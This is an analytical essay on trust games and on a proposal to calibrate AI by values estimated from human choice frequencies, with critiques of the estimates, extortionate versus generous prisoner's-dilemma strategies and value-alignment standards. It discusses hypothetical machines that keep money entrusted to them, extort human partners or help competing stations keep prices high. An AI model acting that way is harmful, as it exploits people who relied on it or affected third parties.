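# Trust and trustworthiness as measured human values for calibrating AI in non-cooperative games

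## Trust games and the idea of calibrating an AI by them

A trust game is a two-player experiment in which one player can put money at risk by relying on the other, who can then honour that trust or profit by betraying it. Economists use such games to measure how readily people trust strangers and how often those strangers prove trustworthy. The players are strangers, they usually play once, and the experimenter pays them in cash according to their choices. Wang, Wan and Wang (2017), in *Using experimental game theory to transit human values to ethical AI*, proposed taking a number from the results and building it into AI systems that deal with people in similar situations. Whether that is sensible depends on what the games measure, which in turn depends on their rules.

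A game in the technical sense specifies the players, what each of them can do, in what order and with what knowledge, and what each receives in every possible outcome. A game is non-cooperative when the players choose separately and cannot make binding agreements. The players need not be hostile. Two people who would both gain from a bargain and both want it are still playing a non-cooperative game if neither can hold the other to a promise.

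Game theorists predict play in such games by looking for a Nash equilibrium, which is a set of strategies, one for each player, where no player could gain by changing only their own strategy. An equilibrium need not be good for anyone.

### The binary trust game

In the binary trust game, each player chooses once between two options. Smith and Wilson (2014), in *Fair and Impartial Spectators in Experimental Economic Behavior*, describe a version in which the first mover can stop, which gives both players 10 dollars, or trust, which passes the decision to the second mover. She can then return, which gives him 15 dollars and herself 25, or keep, which gives him nothing and herself 40.

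| Choices | First mover receives | Second mover receives | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| He stops | $10 | $10 | $20 |
| He trusts, she returns | $15 | $25 | $40 |
| He trusts, she keeps | $0 | $40 | $40 |

To solve the game, start at the end. A second mover who cares only about her own money compares 25 dollars with 40 and keeps. A first mover who cares only about his own money, and who knows this about her, compares 10 dollars from stopping with nothing from trusting, and stops. Both go home with 10 dollars, although they could have had 15 and 25. (Real players depart from this a good deal: nearly half of the first movers in the experiments that Smith and Wilson pool chose to trust.)

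Economists call this method backward induction. Its result is a subgame-perfect equilibrium, in which every choice is the player's best from that point on. Nash equilibrium is a looser standard. The first mover still stops, but the second mover may plan to return half the time, since her turn never comes and the plan doesn't affect her payoff. Backward induction rules out this plan because returning wouldn't be her best choice if her turn did come.

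The players stay at 10 dollars each because they have no contract. If the second mover could commit in advance to returning money, a self-interested first mover would trust her, and she would earn 25. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* makes the same point with smaller sums. The first mover can hand over 3 euros, which then become 6. If the second mover can commit to sending back 4, the first mover ends up with 4 euros instead of 3, and the second with 2 instead of none.

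The exact sums do not matter much. *Trust Games and Beyond* (Alós-Ferrer and Farolfi, 2019) gives the general conditions: the first mover must do best when the second mover returns money, worse when he stops the game, and worst when she keeps the money, while the second mover must do best by keeping the money, worse by returning some, and worst when he stops the game. The paper also adopts the sociologist James Coleman's four defining features of a trust situation: the first mover trusts voluntarily; the second mover acts later; she can abuse his trust only if he has extended it; and if she does, he ends up worse off than if he had never trusted her.

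### The investment game

The investment game replaces the yes-or-no choice with a choice of amount. Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced it in *Trust, reciprocity, and social history* (1995), and it is now so common that many researchers call it "the trust game". According to EconPort's teaching summary of the same title, both players start with 10 dollars. The first mover sends any part of his 10, the experimenter triples it, and the second mover sends back any part of what she received.

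Suppose he sends 5 dollars. She receives 15 and now holds 25. If she sends back 7, he finishes with 12 dollars and she with 18, and both are better off than at the start. If she sends back nothing, he finishes with 5 and she with 25.

If the first mover sends *s* dollars and the second mover returns *r*, the first ends with 10 − *s* + *r* and the second ends with 10 + 3*s* − *r*. A self-interested second mover returns nothing, because returning money only reduces her payoff. A self-interested first mover who foresees this sends nothing, because he would lose whatever he sent. Berg and colleagues had people play only once and with complete anonymity, which removed reputation, contracts and the threat of punishment as reasons for sending money.

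The two payoffs sum to 20 + 2*s*, regardless of the amount returned. *The Causal Effect of Market Priming on Trust* notes that in a similar game, the amount sent determines how much the pair earns and the amount returned only divides it. The same is true of the binary game, where the total rises from 20 dollars to 40 as soon as the first mover trusts, whatever the second mover does next. The first mover therefore decides whether to create wealth at his own risk, while the second mover decides how to split it.

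### Trust, belief and trustworthiness

Trust games measure trust as behaviour, although in ordinary speech the word means something a person thinks or feels. The behaviour is the first mover's choice to put money at risk. His belief is the probability he gives to the second mover returning it.

Many definitions of trust combine an expectation about another person's behaviour with a willingness to act on it. Kuipers (2022), in *Trust and Cooperation*, adopts a definition of trust as a psychological state, "the intention to accept vulnerability based on positive expectations" of another's intentions or behaviour. *The determinants of trust*, a study of six OECD countries, cites another, in which trusting someone means thinking he is likely enough to act to our benefit, or at least not to our harm, that we would consider cooperating with him.

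In the binary game, "enough" means a probability above two thirds, because a first mover who believes that the second mover will return money with probability *p* earns 15*p* dollars on average by trusting, against a certain 10 otherwise. The claim that a self-interested player never trusts therefore has to assume that he expects the other player to be self-interested too. Nobandegani, Rish and Shultz (2023), in *Towards Machines that Trust*, prove the corresponding result for the investment game. In the simplest case, the second mover returns a fixed fraction of what she receives with a fixed probability and otherwise returns nothing. A first mover who maximises his expected money should then send everything if fraction times probability times multiplier exceeds 1, and nothing if the product is below 1. With tripling, he needs to expect back more than a third of what she receives. They then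 trained simple learning agents against programmed partners of this sort, and the agents ended up sending all or nothing as the formula predicts, so they "trusted", in the behavioural sense, purely because the expected return was high enough.

A transfer of 5 dollars also does not by itself show how honest the sender thinks people are. Someone who puts the chance of return at 80 per cent may still choose not to trust because he dislikes gambling or would hate to be cheated by a stranger, while someone who expects nothing back may send money out of generosity. *Decomposing Trust and Trustworthiness* (Ashraf et al., 2006) points to social preferences (concern for other people's payoffs, or for how those payoffs came about) and to norms people have internalised as reasons to trust even where trusting does not pay.

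The second mover shows trustworthiness by returning money when keeping it would pay more. She doesn't need to predict what the first mover will do, because he has already acted, and Ashraf et al. note that trustworthiness never pays in money in a single anonymous round. Her choice is therefore better evidence of her values than his choice is of his, though still imperfect. *The determinants of trust* defines trustworthiness as a willingness to act favourably towards others when they have placed an explicit or implicit demand on us. It is debatable whether an anonymous transfer in a laboratory places a demand on anyone. Smith and Wilson observe that a fair-minded onlooker could approve of keeping the 40 dollars, on the grounds that everyone knew the rules and agreed to play by them.

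*Trust learning in the repeated trust game*, a meta-analysis, distinguishes the general trust that people place in a stranger from the evidence-based trust that replaces it once they have seen how that person behaves. A single round with a stranger measures only general trust, so the distinction will matter for machines that meet the same person many times.

### Utility parameters and the logit choice rule

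To turn choices into numbers, economists write down a utility function, which gives each outcome a score for how much the player wants it. For a purely self-interested player the score is simply her own money. To describe other people they add further terms, and each term comes with a number that fixes how heavily it counts. That number is a utility parameter. A very simple case is

$$U = \text{own money} + a \times \text{other player's money}$$

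where *a* = 0 is pure self-interest and *a* = 0.2 means that a dollar in the stranger's pocket is worth 20 cents in one's own.

A first mover who thinks the odds of return are even expects trusting to earn him 7.50 dollars on average and the second mover 32.50. With *a* = 0 he stops, because 7.50 is less than 10. With *a* = 0.2 he trusts, because trusting scores 7.5 + 6.5 = 14 and stopping scores 10 + 2 = 12. A little generosity is enough because trusting doubles the two players' combined payoff.

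A weight *a* on the other player's money does not plausibly explain why second movers return any. Returning scores 25 + 15*a* for the second mover and keeping scores 40. She therefore returns money only if *a* is above 1, meaning she cares more about the stranger's money than her own. Few people would describe themselves that way, yet many second movers return money. This is one reason economists have tried other terms, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes, a wish to repay a kindness, or a value placed on the act itself.

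Smith and Wilson think people in these games follow rules of conduct that depend on the circumstances. They regard adding a term to a utility function after the results are in as curve fitting, because the term can match the choices without explaining them. Parameters can still be useful under this objection, but if players carry a rule from game to game, a parameter that fits one game may have no meaning in the next.

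People are also inconsistent, and a utility function alone would have the same person choose the same way every time. The logit choice rule deals with this by making better options more likely instead of certain. For the second mover,

$$P(\text{return}) = \frac{e^{\lambda U(\text{return})}}{e^{\lambda U(\text{return})} + e^{\lambda U(\text{keep})}}$$

The precision parameter λ (lambda) determines how closely her choices follow the scores. At λ = 0 she picks at random, and as λ grows she gets closer to always choosing the higher-scoring option. Suppose *a* = 0.6, so that returning has a score of 34 and keeping has a score of 40. She then returns about 35 per cent of the time with λ = 0.1 and about 5 per cent of the time with λ = 0.5.

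The logit rule is one of several formulas used in quantal response equilibrium, which Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2018) describe as a smoothed version of standard game theory. All players choose with noise, and each player's beliefs match the others' noisy choices. This noise can produce a surprising amount of apparent trust. For example, a purely self-interested first mover with λ = 0.1, who correctly expects a 35 per cent chance of return, loses nearly 5 dollars on average by trusting, but under the formula he still trusts about 38 per cent of the time.

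Second movers with different values can return equally often, so inferring values from frequencies is risky. A second mover with *a* = 0 and λ = 0.04, who is entirely selfish and rather careless, also returns about 35 per cent of the time. No amount of data on return rates in this game could distinguish her from the woman with *a* = 0.6 and λ = 0.1. If returning gave the first mover 30 dollars instead of 15, the generous player would return about 57 per cent of the time and the selfish one still about 35. An AI calibrated to the wrong values of *a* and λ would pass any test of return rates in the first game and fail in the second.

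### Why anyone would calibrate an AI this way

Calibration, in the sense that matters here, means setting an artificial agent's parameters so that its choices match a chosen human standard. (Whether people rely on an AI's advice as much as its accuracy warrants, which researchers also discuss under the name of calibrated trust, is a different question.)

The case for calibrating AI by trust games starts with how a machine that maximises only its own payoff would play. As second mover, it would leave a person who trusted it with nothing instead of 10 dollars. As first mover, it would expect people to be as selfish as itself and stop, so the person would get 10 dollars when she could have had 25 or 40. Wang and colleagues give their aim as "avoiding AI to be too tough". Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, argues that an agent whose utility measure leaves out trust and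 the welfare of society will deliberately exploit partners who have made themselves vulnerable, and that people who have met it will then be less willing to cooperate with anyone. In a separate manuscript, he blames the way the problem is described, because when utility is individual gain alone, "there is no way to reason about trust or trustworthiness".

That last claim is a bit too strong for the first mover, since Nobandegani and colleagues' payoff maximiser trusts whenever the odds of being repaid are good enough. The claim is nearly true for the second mover in a single round. When the same parties meet again, a selfish agent may return money to protect future business, so the worry is greatest in brief or anonymous dealings.

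It is less obvious why human behavior should be the standard. A designer could program a trustworthy machine to return money every time. About a third of the second movers in Smith and Wilson's pooled data kept the money, and a machine that matched them would do the same to about a third of the people who trusted it. Human data look more useful for deciding how far a machine should trust a stranger when it moves first, because that depends on how strangers behave, and for predicting how people will respond to the machine.

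A designer who does want to use the human number has to get three steps right. The first is estimation. The choices must determine the parameter, and the parameter must measure what it is named for, which the selfish and careless second mover shows is difficult. The second is transfer, which means using a number from one game, population or kind of player to govern conduct in another. Here the number has to pass from people to a machine, and people may treat a machine differently from a fellow student. The third is generalising from a laboratory round over 40 dollars to dealings outside it, where stakes are larger and laws and reputations matter. Economists call this last property external validity. An estimate that does not transfer describes only the game it came from, however precise it is. If it transfers between laboratory games but does not generalise, it still gives no guidance to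 an agent that buys, sells or negotiates outside the laboratory.

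## The proposal to read a human value off choice frequencies

Wang and colleagues define a human value as whatever drives people's decisions away from the choice that would pay them most. By this definition, every first mover who trusts and every second mover who returns money acts on a human value. They try to express that value in dollars. If people behave as though returning money were worth a few dollars to them on top of what they receive, a designer can add that amount to the payoffs in a machine's program, and the machine should then treat people more as other people would.

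They call the added amount K, the "Kantian value", because in Kant's moral philosophy an action can be right or wrong regardless of its results. They call a player who looks only at his own payoff "Utilitarian", which is confusing because that player is selfish, while a utilitarian in the usual sense wants the greatest happiness for everyone. A utilitarian first mover would have good reason to trust, since trusting doubles the pair's total.

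The definition is also so broad that it would count carelessness, spite and misunderstood instructions as human value, because they too lead people away from the best-paying choice. Wang and colleagues know of competing explanations for why people depart from self-interest, but set them aside because "here we just need to take the value out numerically".

The paper illustrates K with a machine and a person who meet on a bridge too narrow for both. Each can wait or pass. If both wait, each loses 1, and if both pass, each loses 2. If only one passes, that one gains 1 and the other loses 1. Without K, the machine does best to pass when the person waits and to wait when she passes. If K is added to the machine's payoff for waiting and is above 2, waiting is its best choice whatever she does. Wang and colleagues associate an infinite K with a strict Kantian duty and a finite K with moral relativism.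 A machine with a finite K will give up doing the right thing if it gains enough by doing so.

### From frequencies to dollars

Wang and colleagues want to measure K in the trust game, rather than have the designer pick it as on the bridge. They take their data from Smith and Wilson, who pooled three earlier experiments. Of 98 first movers, 52 stopped and 46 trusted. Of the 46 second movers who then had to choose, 31 returned money and 15 kept it.

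The paper writes the game as a table, as if both players chose at the same time. It adds K₁ to the first mover's payoff when he trusts and K₂ to the second mover's payoff when she chooses to be trustworthy. It then assumes that the observed frequencies form a Nash equilibrium in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. In equilibrium, a player randomises only if both options are worth the same to her, because otherwise she would always take the better one. This gives one equation for each player. The paper gives the solutions but omits the short derivation.

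Let *p* be the share of first movers who trust and *q* the share of second movers who return. A first mover gets 10 dollars by stopping and an average of 15*q* + K₁ by trusting. These are equal when

$$K_1 = 10 - 15q = 10 - 15 \times 0.67 \approx 0$$

A second mover gets to act with probability *p*, and returning then costs her 15 dollars, because she receives 25 instead of 40. The table credits her with K₂ for planning to return, whether or not her turn comes. Her two plans are equally good when

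$$K_2 = 15p = 15 \times 0.47 \approx 7$$

The human value of trusting, K₁, is about zero, and the human value of being trustworthy, K₂, is about 7 dollars. The paper prints the result as K₁ ≃ $0 and K₁ ≃ $7, where the second subscript should be a 2. It also gives the frequencies as 0.45 for trust and 0.66 for return, when the data give 0.47 and 0.67. Neither slip matters much, since the paper's own frequencies lead to 10 cents and 6.75 dollars. Sampling error matters somewhat more, because with this few players a conventional 95 per cent margin puts K₁ anywhere from about −2 to 2 dollars and K₂ from about 5.50 to 8.50.

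### What the two numbers measure

K₂ is supposed to measure trustworthiness, but its formula contains only *p*, the rate at which first movers trust. The second movers' conduct appears instead in K₁, the supposed value of trusting, which does not depend on how often first movers trust. This is a general feature of mixed equilibria, where each player's frequencies are those that keep the other player indifferent.

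The two equations work badly when applied to other results that Smith and Wilson report. Their paper does not make this check, and the values of K below do not appear in it. In one of the pooled studies, Cox and Deck ran two versions of the game. In the ordinary version, the experimenter could tell who had chosen what, and 8 of 25 second movers kept the money. In the other, each player's choice was also hidden from the experimenter, and 10 of 14 kept it. Because first movers trusted at the same rate in both versions, the equations give second movers the same K₂, although their rate of return fell from 68 per cent to 29 per cent. The equations also give first movers a K₁ of about zero in the ordinary version and nearly 6 dollars in the other, even though their behaviour did not change.

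Other experiments give similar results. Gillies and Rigdon compared the standard game with a "private" version in which each player saw only their own payoffs. Smith and Wilson describe a game with different sums, in which stopping gives each player $20, returning gives each $25, and keeping gives the first mover $15 and the second $30.

| Game | Trusted | Returned | K₁ (trusting) | K₂ (returning) |
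|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data | 47% | 67% | about $0 | $7.00 |
| Gillies and Rigdon, payoffs known | 42% | 67% | $0 | $6.30 |
| Gillies and Rigdon, payoffs private | 33% | 20% | $7.00 | $5.00 |
| Game with different sums | 63% | 65% | −$1.50 | $3.15 |

When the payoffs became private, second movers nearly stopped returning money, yet their K₂ fell by only 1.30 dollars. First movers trusted less often, yet according to the equations they had come to value trusting at 7 dollars. They far more likely failed to foresee how few people would repay them, since they couldn't see how much the second mover would gain by keeping the money. In the game with different sums, second movers returned money about as often as in the pooled data, but their K₂ was less than half as large. Wang and colleagues hope to apply the parameters to AI "in similar non-cooperation game condition", but in these results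 the parameters do not carry over from one trust game to another among people.

One cell of the paper's table has a separate problem. If the first mover stops, the second mover never acts, but she still receives K₂ if she had planned to return money. If she received K₂ only for actually returning money, both the 15-dollar cost and the reward would arise only when her turn came. *p* would then cancel out, and she would be indifferent at exactly 15 dollars, whatever anyone's frequencies were. The figure of 7 dollars results only from rewarding her for an untested intention.

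A machine with a K₂ of 7 would not repay trust, even if that number reflects how much people value being the sort of person who would. Once a first mover has trusted it, returning money is worth 25 + 7 = 32 dollars to it and keeping the money is worth 40, so it always keeps the money. It would need a K₂ above 15 to return any. A first mover who understood this would stop trusting it. Wang and colleagues wanted to keep AI from being too tough, but their number would not make it any less tough as second mover.

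The machine would behave even more strangely if it had to commit in advance. Planning to return would gain it 7 dollars for certain and cost it 15 dollars times the chance of being trusted. It would therefore plan to return only if it expected fewer than about 47 per cent of people to trust it, so expecting more trust would make it less trustworthy.

Writing the game as a table of simultaneous choices also matters in practice. Gillies and Rigdon asked one group of second movers to decide as if the first mover had trusted them, knowing that the decision would count only if he had. In this group, 20 out of 43 returned money, compared with 14 out of 21 who responded to an actual act of trust. Smith and Wilson think the order of play matters because a first mover who has already acted has shown his intentions. The paper takes pooled data from people who had seen the first mover act and uses the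 data in a table for people who have not.

Expected payoff alone could explain K₁, which is simpler than adding a value. A first mover who faces a 67 per cent chance of return earns an average of 10.11 dollars by trusting and 10 by stopping, so the two choices have nearly equal expected payoffs. This does not show that the 46 who trusted were calculating, since some of them may have trusted out of generosity.

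### Repairing the estimate

These faults undermine the equilibrium calculation but not the idea of attaching a value to an action. If K counts only when a second mover actually returns money, and if she chooses consistently, her choice shows whether her K is above or below 15 dollars. On that reading, about two thirds of second movers have a K above 15 dollars and one third have a K below it, so people differ in how they value returning money. In the paper's equilibrium, every second mover is indifferent and chooses at random with the same probabilities. That fits poorly with a study by Rigdon, McCabe and Smith in which players' first decisions strongly predicted how they behaved over the following 19 rounds.

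To locate K more exactly, an experimenter could vary the cost of returning. Smith and Wilson's two games happen to do this, although with different people and different sums for stopping. Returning cost 15 dollars in one and 5 in the other, and the share who returned was 67 per cent and 65 per cent. If each person carried a fixed K around, more of them should have returned when it was cheap. Either very few people have a K between 5 and 15 dollars, or second movers are not weighing a fixed sum of money against the cost. (Fitting a logit rule or a dislike of unequal payoffs to the same choices is another way round the problem.)

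Another result counts against attaching K to the act of returning money alone. In the cheaper game, McCabe, Rigdon and Smith removed the first mover's choice, so that play always passed to the second mover. Second movers had the same two options with the same payoffs, but the share who returned money fell from 65 per cent to 33. If K belonged to the act alone, that share should not have changed. It would be better to attach K to returning money to someone who chose to take a risk on you, which makes K part of a rule about how to respond to trust.

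Measuring K in dollars is also a problem. A machine with a K of $16 returns money in the original game, where returning costs $15, but keeps it if all the sums are multiplied by ten and returning costs $150. People do not seem to work this way. Smith and Wilson cite experiments in which raising the stakes tenfold made no significant difference in the ultimatum game, where one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. That is a different game, but the result suggests that a designer should scale K with the stakes, or make it infinite and accept that the machine will then return money whatever it costs.

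A machine that moves first can use the return rate directly as a forecast and doesn't need K₁. A designer who wants a machine that moves second to resemble people could skip K and program it to return money 67 per cent of the time. That would reproduce the data exactly, at least in this game, and make clear that resembling people includes keeping the money the other 33 per cent of the time.

### Judging an algorithm by its payoff line

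The paper's second method looks at how people fare when they deal with the machine, without addressing the machine's motives. It uses the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose simultaneously in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Each scores 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector scores 5 and the cooperator 0.

In 2012, Press and Dyson found a family of strategies for this game, now called zero-determinant strategies, that tie the two players' long-run average scores together along a straight line, whatever the other player does. Each consists of just four probabilities of cooperating, one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The extortionate strategy that Wang and colleagues test cooperates 69 per cent of the time after both players have cooperated and 54 per cent of the time after it has defected against a cooperator,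 and otherwise never. It enforces

$$s_{\text{human}} - 1 = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(s_{\text{machine}} - 1)$$

so for every point that the person earns above the mutual-defection score, the machine earns three. Her best reply is still to cooperate in every round, which brings her about 1.9 points a round and the machine about 3.7.

The generous strategy always cooperates after the other player has cooperated, and sometimes even after she has defected. It enforces

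$$3 - s_{\text{human}} = \tfrac{1}{3}\,(3 - s_{\text{machine}})$$

Under the generous strategy, if the two earn less than 3 points each, the machine falls three times as far below 3 as the person does. Both do best when each earns 3 points. Wang and colleagues judge this strategy ethical because that outcome is fair and efficient, and they judge the extortionate strategy unethical.

Such a test would be less necessary if people reliably refused to put up with extortion. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner’s dilemma*, had 60 students play 60 rounds each against extortionate and generous strategies, without telling them that their opponent was a computer. The students cooperated in 34 per cent of rounds against the extortionate strategies and 68 per cent against the generous ones, although cooperating earned them more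 in both cases. They gave up money to hurt the extortioners, and the computer earned over 18 per cent more with the generous strategies than with the extortionate ones.

In the later experiment behind the paper's test, extortion earned more than generosity under one condition. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016), in *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, varied the number of rounds and whether the 256 participants knew they were playing a computer. When participants knew this and played 500 rounds, they cooperated with the extortioner about as often as with the generous strategy. The extortioner averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous strategy 2.26. A firm whose customers know they are dealing with software, and deal with it often, might therefore profit from extortion, even though it fails the paper's test.

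The test as the paper presents it is limited because most algorithms do not enforce a linear relation between the players' payoffs. *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Knight, Harper and colleagues, 2024) presents a version that works from a record of play. It estimates the four probabilities from a strategy's moves, then calculates how far they lie from the nearest extortionate strategy. In a tournament of 204 strategies, the top scorers cooperated with one another and extorted many of the weaker ones. An algorithm could therefore pass a test against a strong opponent and still exploit weaker ones, so a tester would need to include weaker opponents too.

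The payoff line measures conduct well enough, but Wang and colleagues supply the standard themselves when they say that 3 points each is fair. They also compare the strategies with four traits that the political scientist Robert Axelrod found in the winners of his computer tournaments, such as never being the first to defect. This procedure does not take a value from how people behave, whereas the trust game uses people's behaviour as the standard. That standard needs more defence than the paper gives it.

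### Which human standard to copy

Suppose a designer has solved the estimation problem and can make a machine return money exactly as often as people do. The machine would then betray about one in three of those who trust it.

There is a case for the proposal. People know from experience roughly how far to rely on strangers, and a machine that behaved like a typical stranger would not upset their expectations. The designer would also not be imposing a private morality on anyone. Finally, researchers can observe and count choices, and Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, grants that this is an advantage of aligning AI with the preferences people reveal in their behaviour.

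Gabriel nevertheless rejects the idea that this could be enough. People can be mistaken, so what they ought to do does not follow from what they do, and AI, he writes, "cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices". He adds that anyone who uses such data still has to decide whose behaviour to include and whether to leave out people who are plainly unethical. In the trust game, that would mean deciding whether the 15 who kept the money belong in the sample. Excluding them would make the standard "always return", but that standard would come from the designer's moral judgement rather than from the data.

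Another difficulty is that typical conduct in the experiments depends on whether people can be identified. Second movers returned money 68 per cent of the time when the experimenter could identify them and 29 per cent when nobody could. Software cannot be embarrassed, which suggests it is more like the second group, but its owner keeps records of what it does, which suggests it is more like the first. A designer who picks one of these conditions is therefore choosing how honest the machine should be.

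A defender of typical conduct as the standard for AI could appeal instead to what people believe is right. Gabriel is sympathetic to this, since shared moral beliefs help communities cooperate, and aligning AI with them may be prudent even if there are no objective moral facts. But aligning AI with moral beliefs requires different data. Someone who kept 40 dollars may well think she should have returned some. To learn what people believe, an experimenter would have to ask them to judge the choice, preferably when they had no money at stake.

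Another candidate is the conduct of the person the machine represents, since it seems natural that a machine acting for a particular owner should do what she would have done. Each owner would get an agent that bargains as generously or as hard as she does, and she would answer for its conduct. This avoids averaging over strangers and respects the differences between people.

"What she would have done" can mean several things. Gabriel distinguishes an agent that follows a person's instructions from one that follows her intentions, her revealed preferences, the preferences she would have if informed and rational, her interests, or values. In the trust game these can call for different actions. An owner who tells her agent to make as much money as possible has instructed it to keep the 40 dollars, though she may have taken it for granted that it wouldn't cheat anyone. Her past choices may show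 what she prefers, but only for situations she has met, and many utility functions fit the same behaviour. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that behaviour alone cannot separate what a person wants from the mistakes she makes in pursuing it. Even a preference for simpler explanations does not rule out absurd ones, such as that she is trying to get the opposite of what she wants.

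Suppose, though, that the owner is clear that she would keep the money and wants her agent to do the same. The loss falls on the first mover, who never agreed to be governed by her preferences. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (Gabriel and Ghazavi, 2021) observes that most technical work on alignment considers one person and one agent, and calls for serious thought about alignment with society as well. A trust game always involves a second person. Gabriel's discussion of interests covers this case fairly directly. He argues that stealing may be in a person's interest, but this does not entitle them to steal, and it would be wrong for an AI to steal on their behalf.

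The owner can fairly object that if her agent is more honest than she is, she bears the cost, and she may switch to a less scrupulous one. The pooled data give a rough idea of that cost. Second movers earned an average of 19.34 dollars, counting those whose partners stopped. An agent that always returned money would earn 10 + 15*p* dollars, where *p* is the share of first movers who trusted it. That is about 17 dollars if people trusted it as often as they trusted one another in the experiments, which was 47 per cent of the time. It would match the average if about 62 per cent trusted it. A strict agent is therefore a good investment only if people can tell that it is strict. Otherwise its owner loses money, and a designer who relies on owners' self-interest will not get trustworthy machines.

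Zhi-Xuan and colleagues defend a stricter standard. They argue that an AI system should follow norms suited to its role, and that the people it affects should negotiate these norms. They do not want it simply to match one person's preferences or the sum of everyone's. A good assistant, on their account, promotes its user's interests within limits and may refuse to harm others for her. Preferences still matter as information about what people value, but they are not the target. They point out that much current training already works this way. When companies train language models on human ratings, the raters usually judge whether an answer is helpful or harmless, which is a judgement about how an assistant should behave and need not be what the rater personally wants. The equivalent here would be to ask people how a machine holding someone else's money ought to act. (Whether people who instruct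 machines do ask more of them than of themselves is an empirical matter.)

A rule of always returning money does well on one test that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention, whether everyone gains relative to a fair starting point. If the starting point is 10 dollars each, the first mover gains 5 and the second mover gains 15. A rule that allows the second mover's agent to keep the money leaves the first mover 10 dollars worse off whenever the agent keeps it, so he has an obvious reason to reject that rule. The second mover's owner can complain only that she might have had 40 dollars, but that was possible only because the first mover trusted her agent.

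People may not agree on norms. Smith and Wilson's fair-minded onlooker, for example, could approve of keeping the money. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that a machine can follow norms that people would agree to if they bargained, even where they haven't, and that disagreement does little harm where one party's machine hardly affects anyone else. Where it does affect others, they expect people to agree at least on minimal standards. They also think norms are easier to agree on than a ranking of every possible outcome, which seems right. The appeal to hypothetical agreement is weaker, because whoever works out what people would agree to has considerable freedom in choosing the answer, and that would often be the company that sells the machine.

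First and second movers can be held to different standards. Smith and Wilson take from Adam Smith the principle that kindness is always voluntary, so nobody has grounds to resent its absence, whereas people do have grounds to resent someone who takes advantage of their trust. A first mover who stops has wronged no one, so how much a machine risks when it moves first can depend on its owner's attitude to risk and a forecast of how strangers behave. A shared rule should govern what the machine does with money entrusted to it. Gabriel describes a general form of this arrangement, in which a person can direct the AI within constraints that protect others.

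The rule would still have to fit the AI's role, because honouring trust is not always good for everyone affected. One of Wang and colleagues' examples of a non-cooperative game is a petrol station's pricing robot in a price war with the station next door. If the two stations trusted each other not to undercut, and neither did, both would score well for trust and trustworthiness. Prices would stay high, but the payoff table would not include the drivers' losses.

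## Laboratory experiments on trust and return

Wang and colleagues' estimates come from 98 pairs, a small part of the laboratory evidence on trust. Far more people have played the investment game, which measures how much one player risks and how much the other returns. Results vary widely with the procedure, and the average amount sent does not show why people sent it.

### The original investment game

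Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe had 32 pairs of undergraduates at the University of Minnesota play the investment game once, under a double-blind procedure in which neither the other players nor the experimenters could tell who had made which decision. In a later experiment, reported in *How to identify trust and reciprocity*, Cox (2004) arranged this by having each participant draw a sealed envelope with a lettered key inside. Participants gave only the letter when making decisions, and afterwards used the key to collect cash from a mailbox while the experimenter was out of the room.

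According to EconPort, all but two of the first movers in Berg and colleagues' experiment sent something, and five sent their whole $10. The average amount sent was $5.16. Of the 28 second movers whose partners had sent more than $1, 12 returned $1 or nothing, and another 12 returned more than the first mover had sent. Cox gives the average return as $4.66, so first movers lost 50 cents on average by trusting. Ashraf et al. report that first movers have also lost money in many later experiments.

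Berg and colleagues then ran the game with 28 new pairs, who first read a summary of how the earlier 32 had played. They thought first movers might take the summary as a warning that many people keep the money, or might notice the good average returns on transfers of $5 and $10. First movers sent an average of $5.36, about as much as before, but they got back $6.46, a gain of $1.10.

Second movers returned about 30 per cent of what they received in the group without the summary and about 40 per cent in the group with it. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, so it may be chance. It would still change what a machine that maximises its expected money does. Because the amount sent is tripled, such a machine breaks even when second movers return a third, so it would send nothing if calibrated to the group without the summary and everything if calibrated to the group with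 it. Human first movers sent about half in both groups.

### How much the procedure matters

*Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011) is a meta-analysis that statistically combines the results of 162 replications of this experiment, with more than 23,000 participants. Researchers had often changed the procedure to save money or time, usually assuming that the change would not matter.

Results vary widely between studies. In *Cultures of Kindness*, an earlier version of their meta-analysis with 84 replications from 29 countries, Johnson and Mislin cite one study in which first movers sent 31 per cent of their money on average and another in which they sent 76 per cent. They estimate that differences in procedure explain about 40 per cent of the variation between studies in the amount sent and about 30 per cent of the variation in the share returned.

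The table lists the effects of procedure from the 2011 analysis. Johnson and Mislin suggested the reasons in the earlier version but did not test them separately.

| Feature of the experiment | Effect | Suggested reason |
|---|---|---|
| Experimenter pays only some players, drawn at random | First movers send less | Sending carries an extra risk |
| Simulated partner | First movers send less | People treat computers differently from people |
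| Lower multiplier | Second movers return less | They have less money to be generous with |
| Each person plays both roles | Second movers return less | They feel less responsible for any one partner |
| Students as second movers | Second movers return less | Younger people tend to give less |
| Double-blind procedure | No significant effect | (They had expected less sending and less return) |

The result for simulated partners is weak evidence of how people treat machines. Experimenters in those studies generally told participants that they were playing a real person, and many did not check whether participants believed it. First movers may have sent less because they suspected a trick. The earlier version, with fewer studies, found no effect of simulated partners on the amount sent.

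That version did find that first movers sent a smaller share when they had more to start with, and when the second mover also had starting money. The second effect makes sense, because a first mover who is the only one with money may send some just to make the two more equal. The effect of the first mover's starting amount is less certain, since *Trust games* (2011) does not list it among the main findings from the larger set of studies.

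The lack of a double-blind effect in Johnson and Mislin's meta-analysis is surprising because second movers in Cox and Deck's binary game returned money much less often when the experimenter could not identify them. But only 14 second movers played under that condition, and the meta-analysis excluded binary games because such games do not show degrees of trust. Cox and Deck did compare the two procedures directly, though, whereas the meta-analysis compares studies that differ in many other ways. I think we can conclude only that anonymity affects returns less reliably than the binary game suggested.

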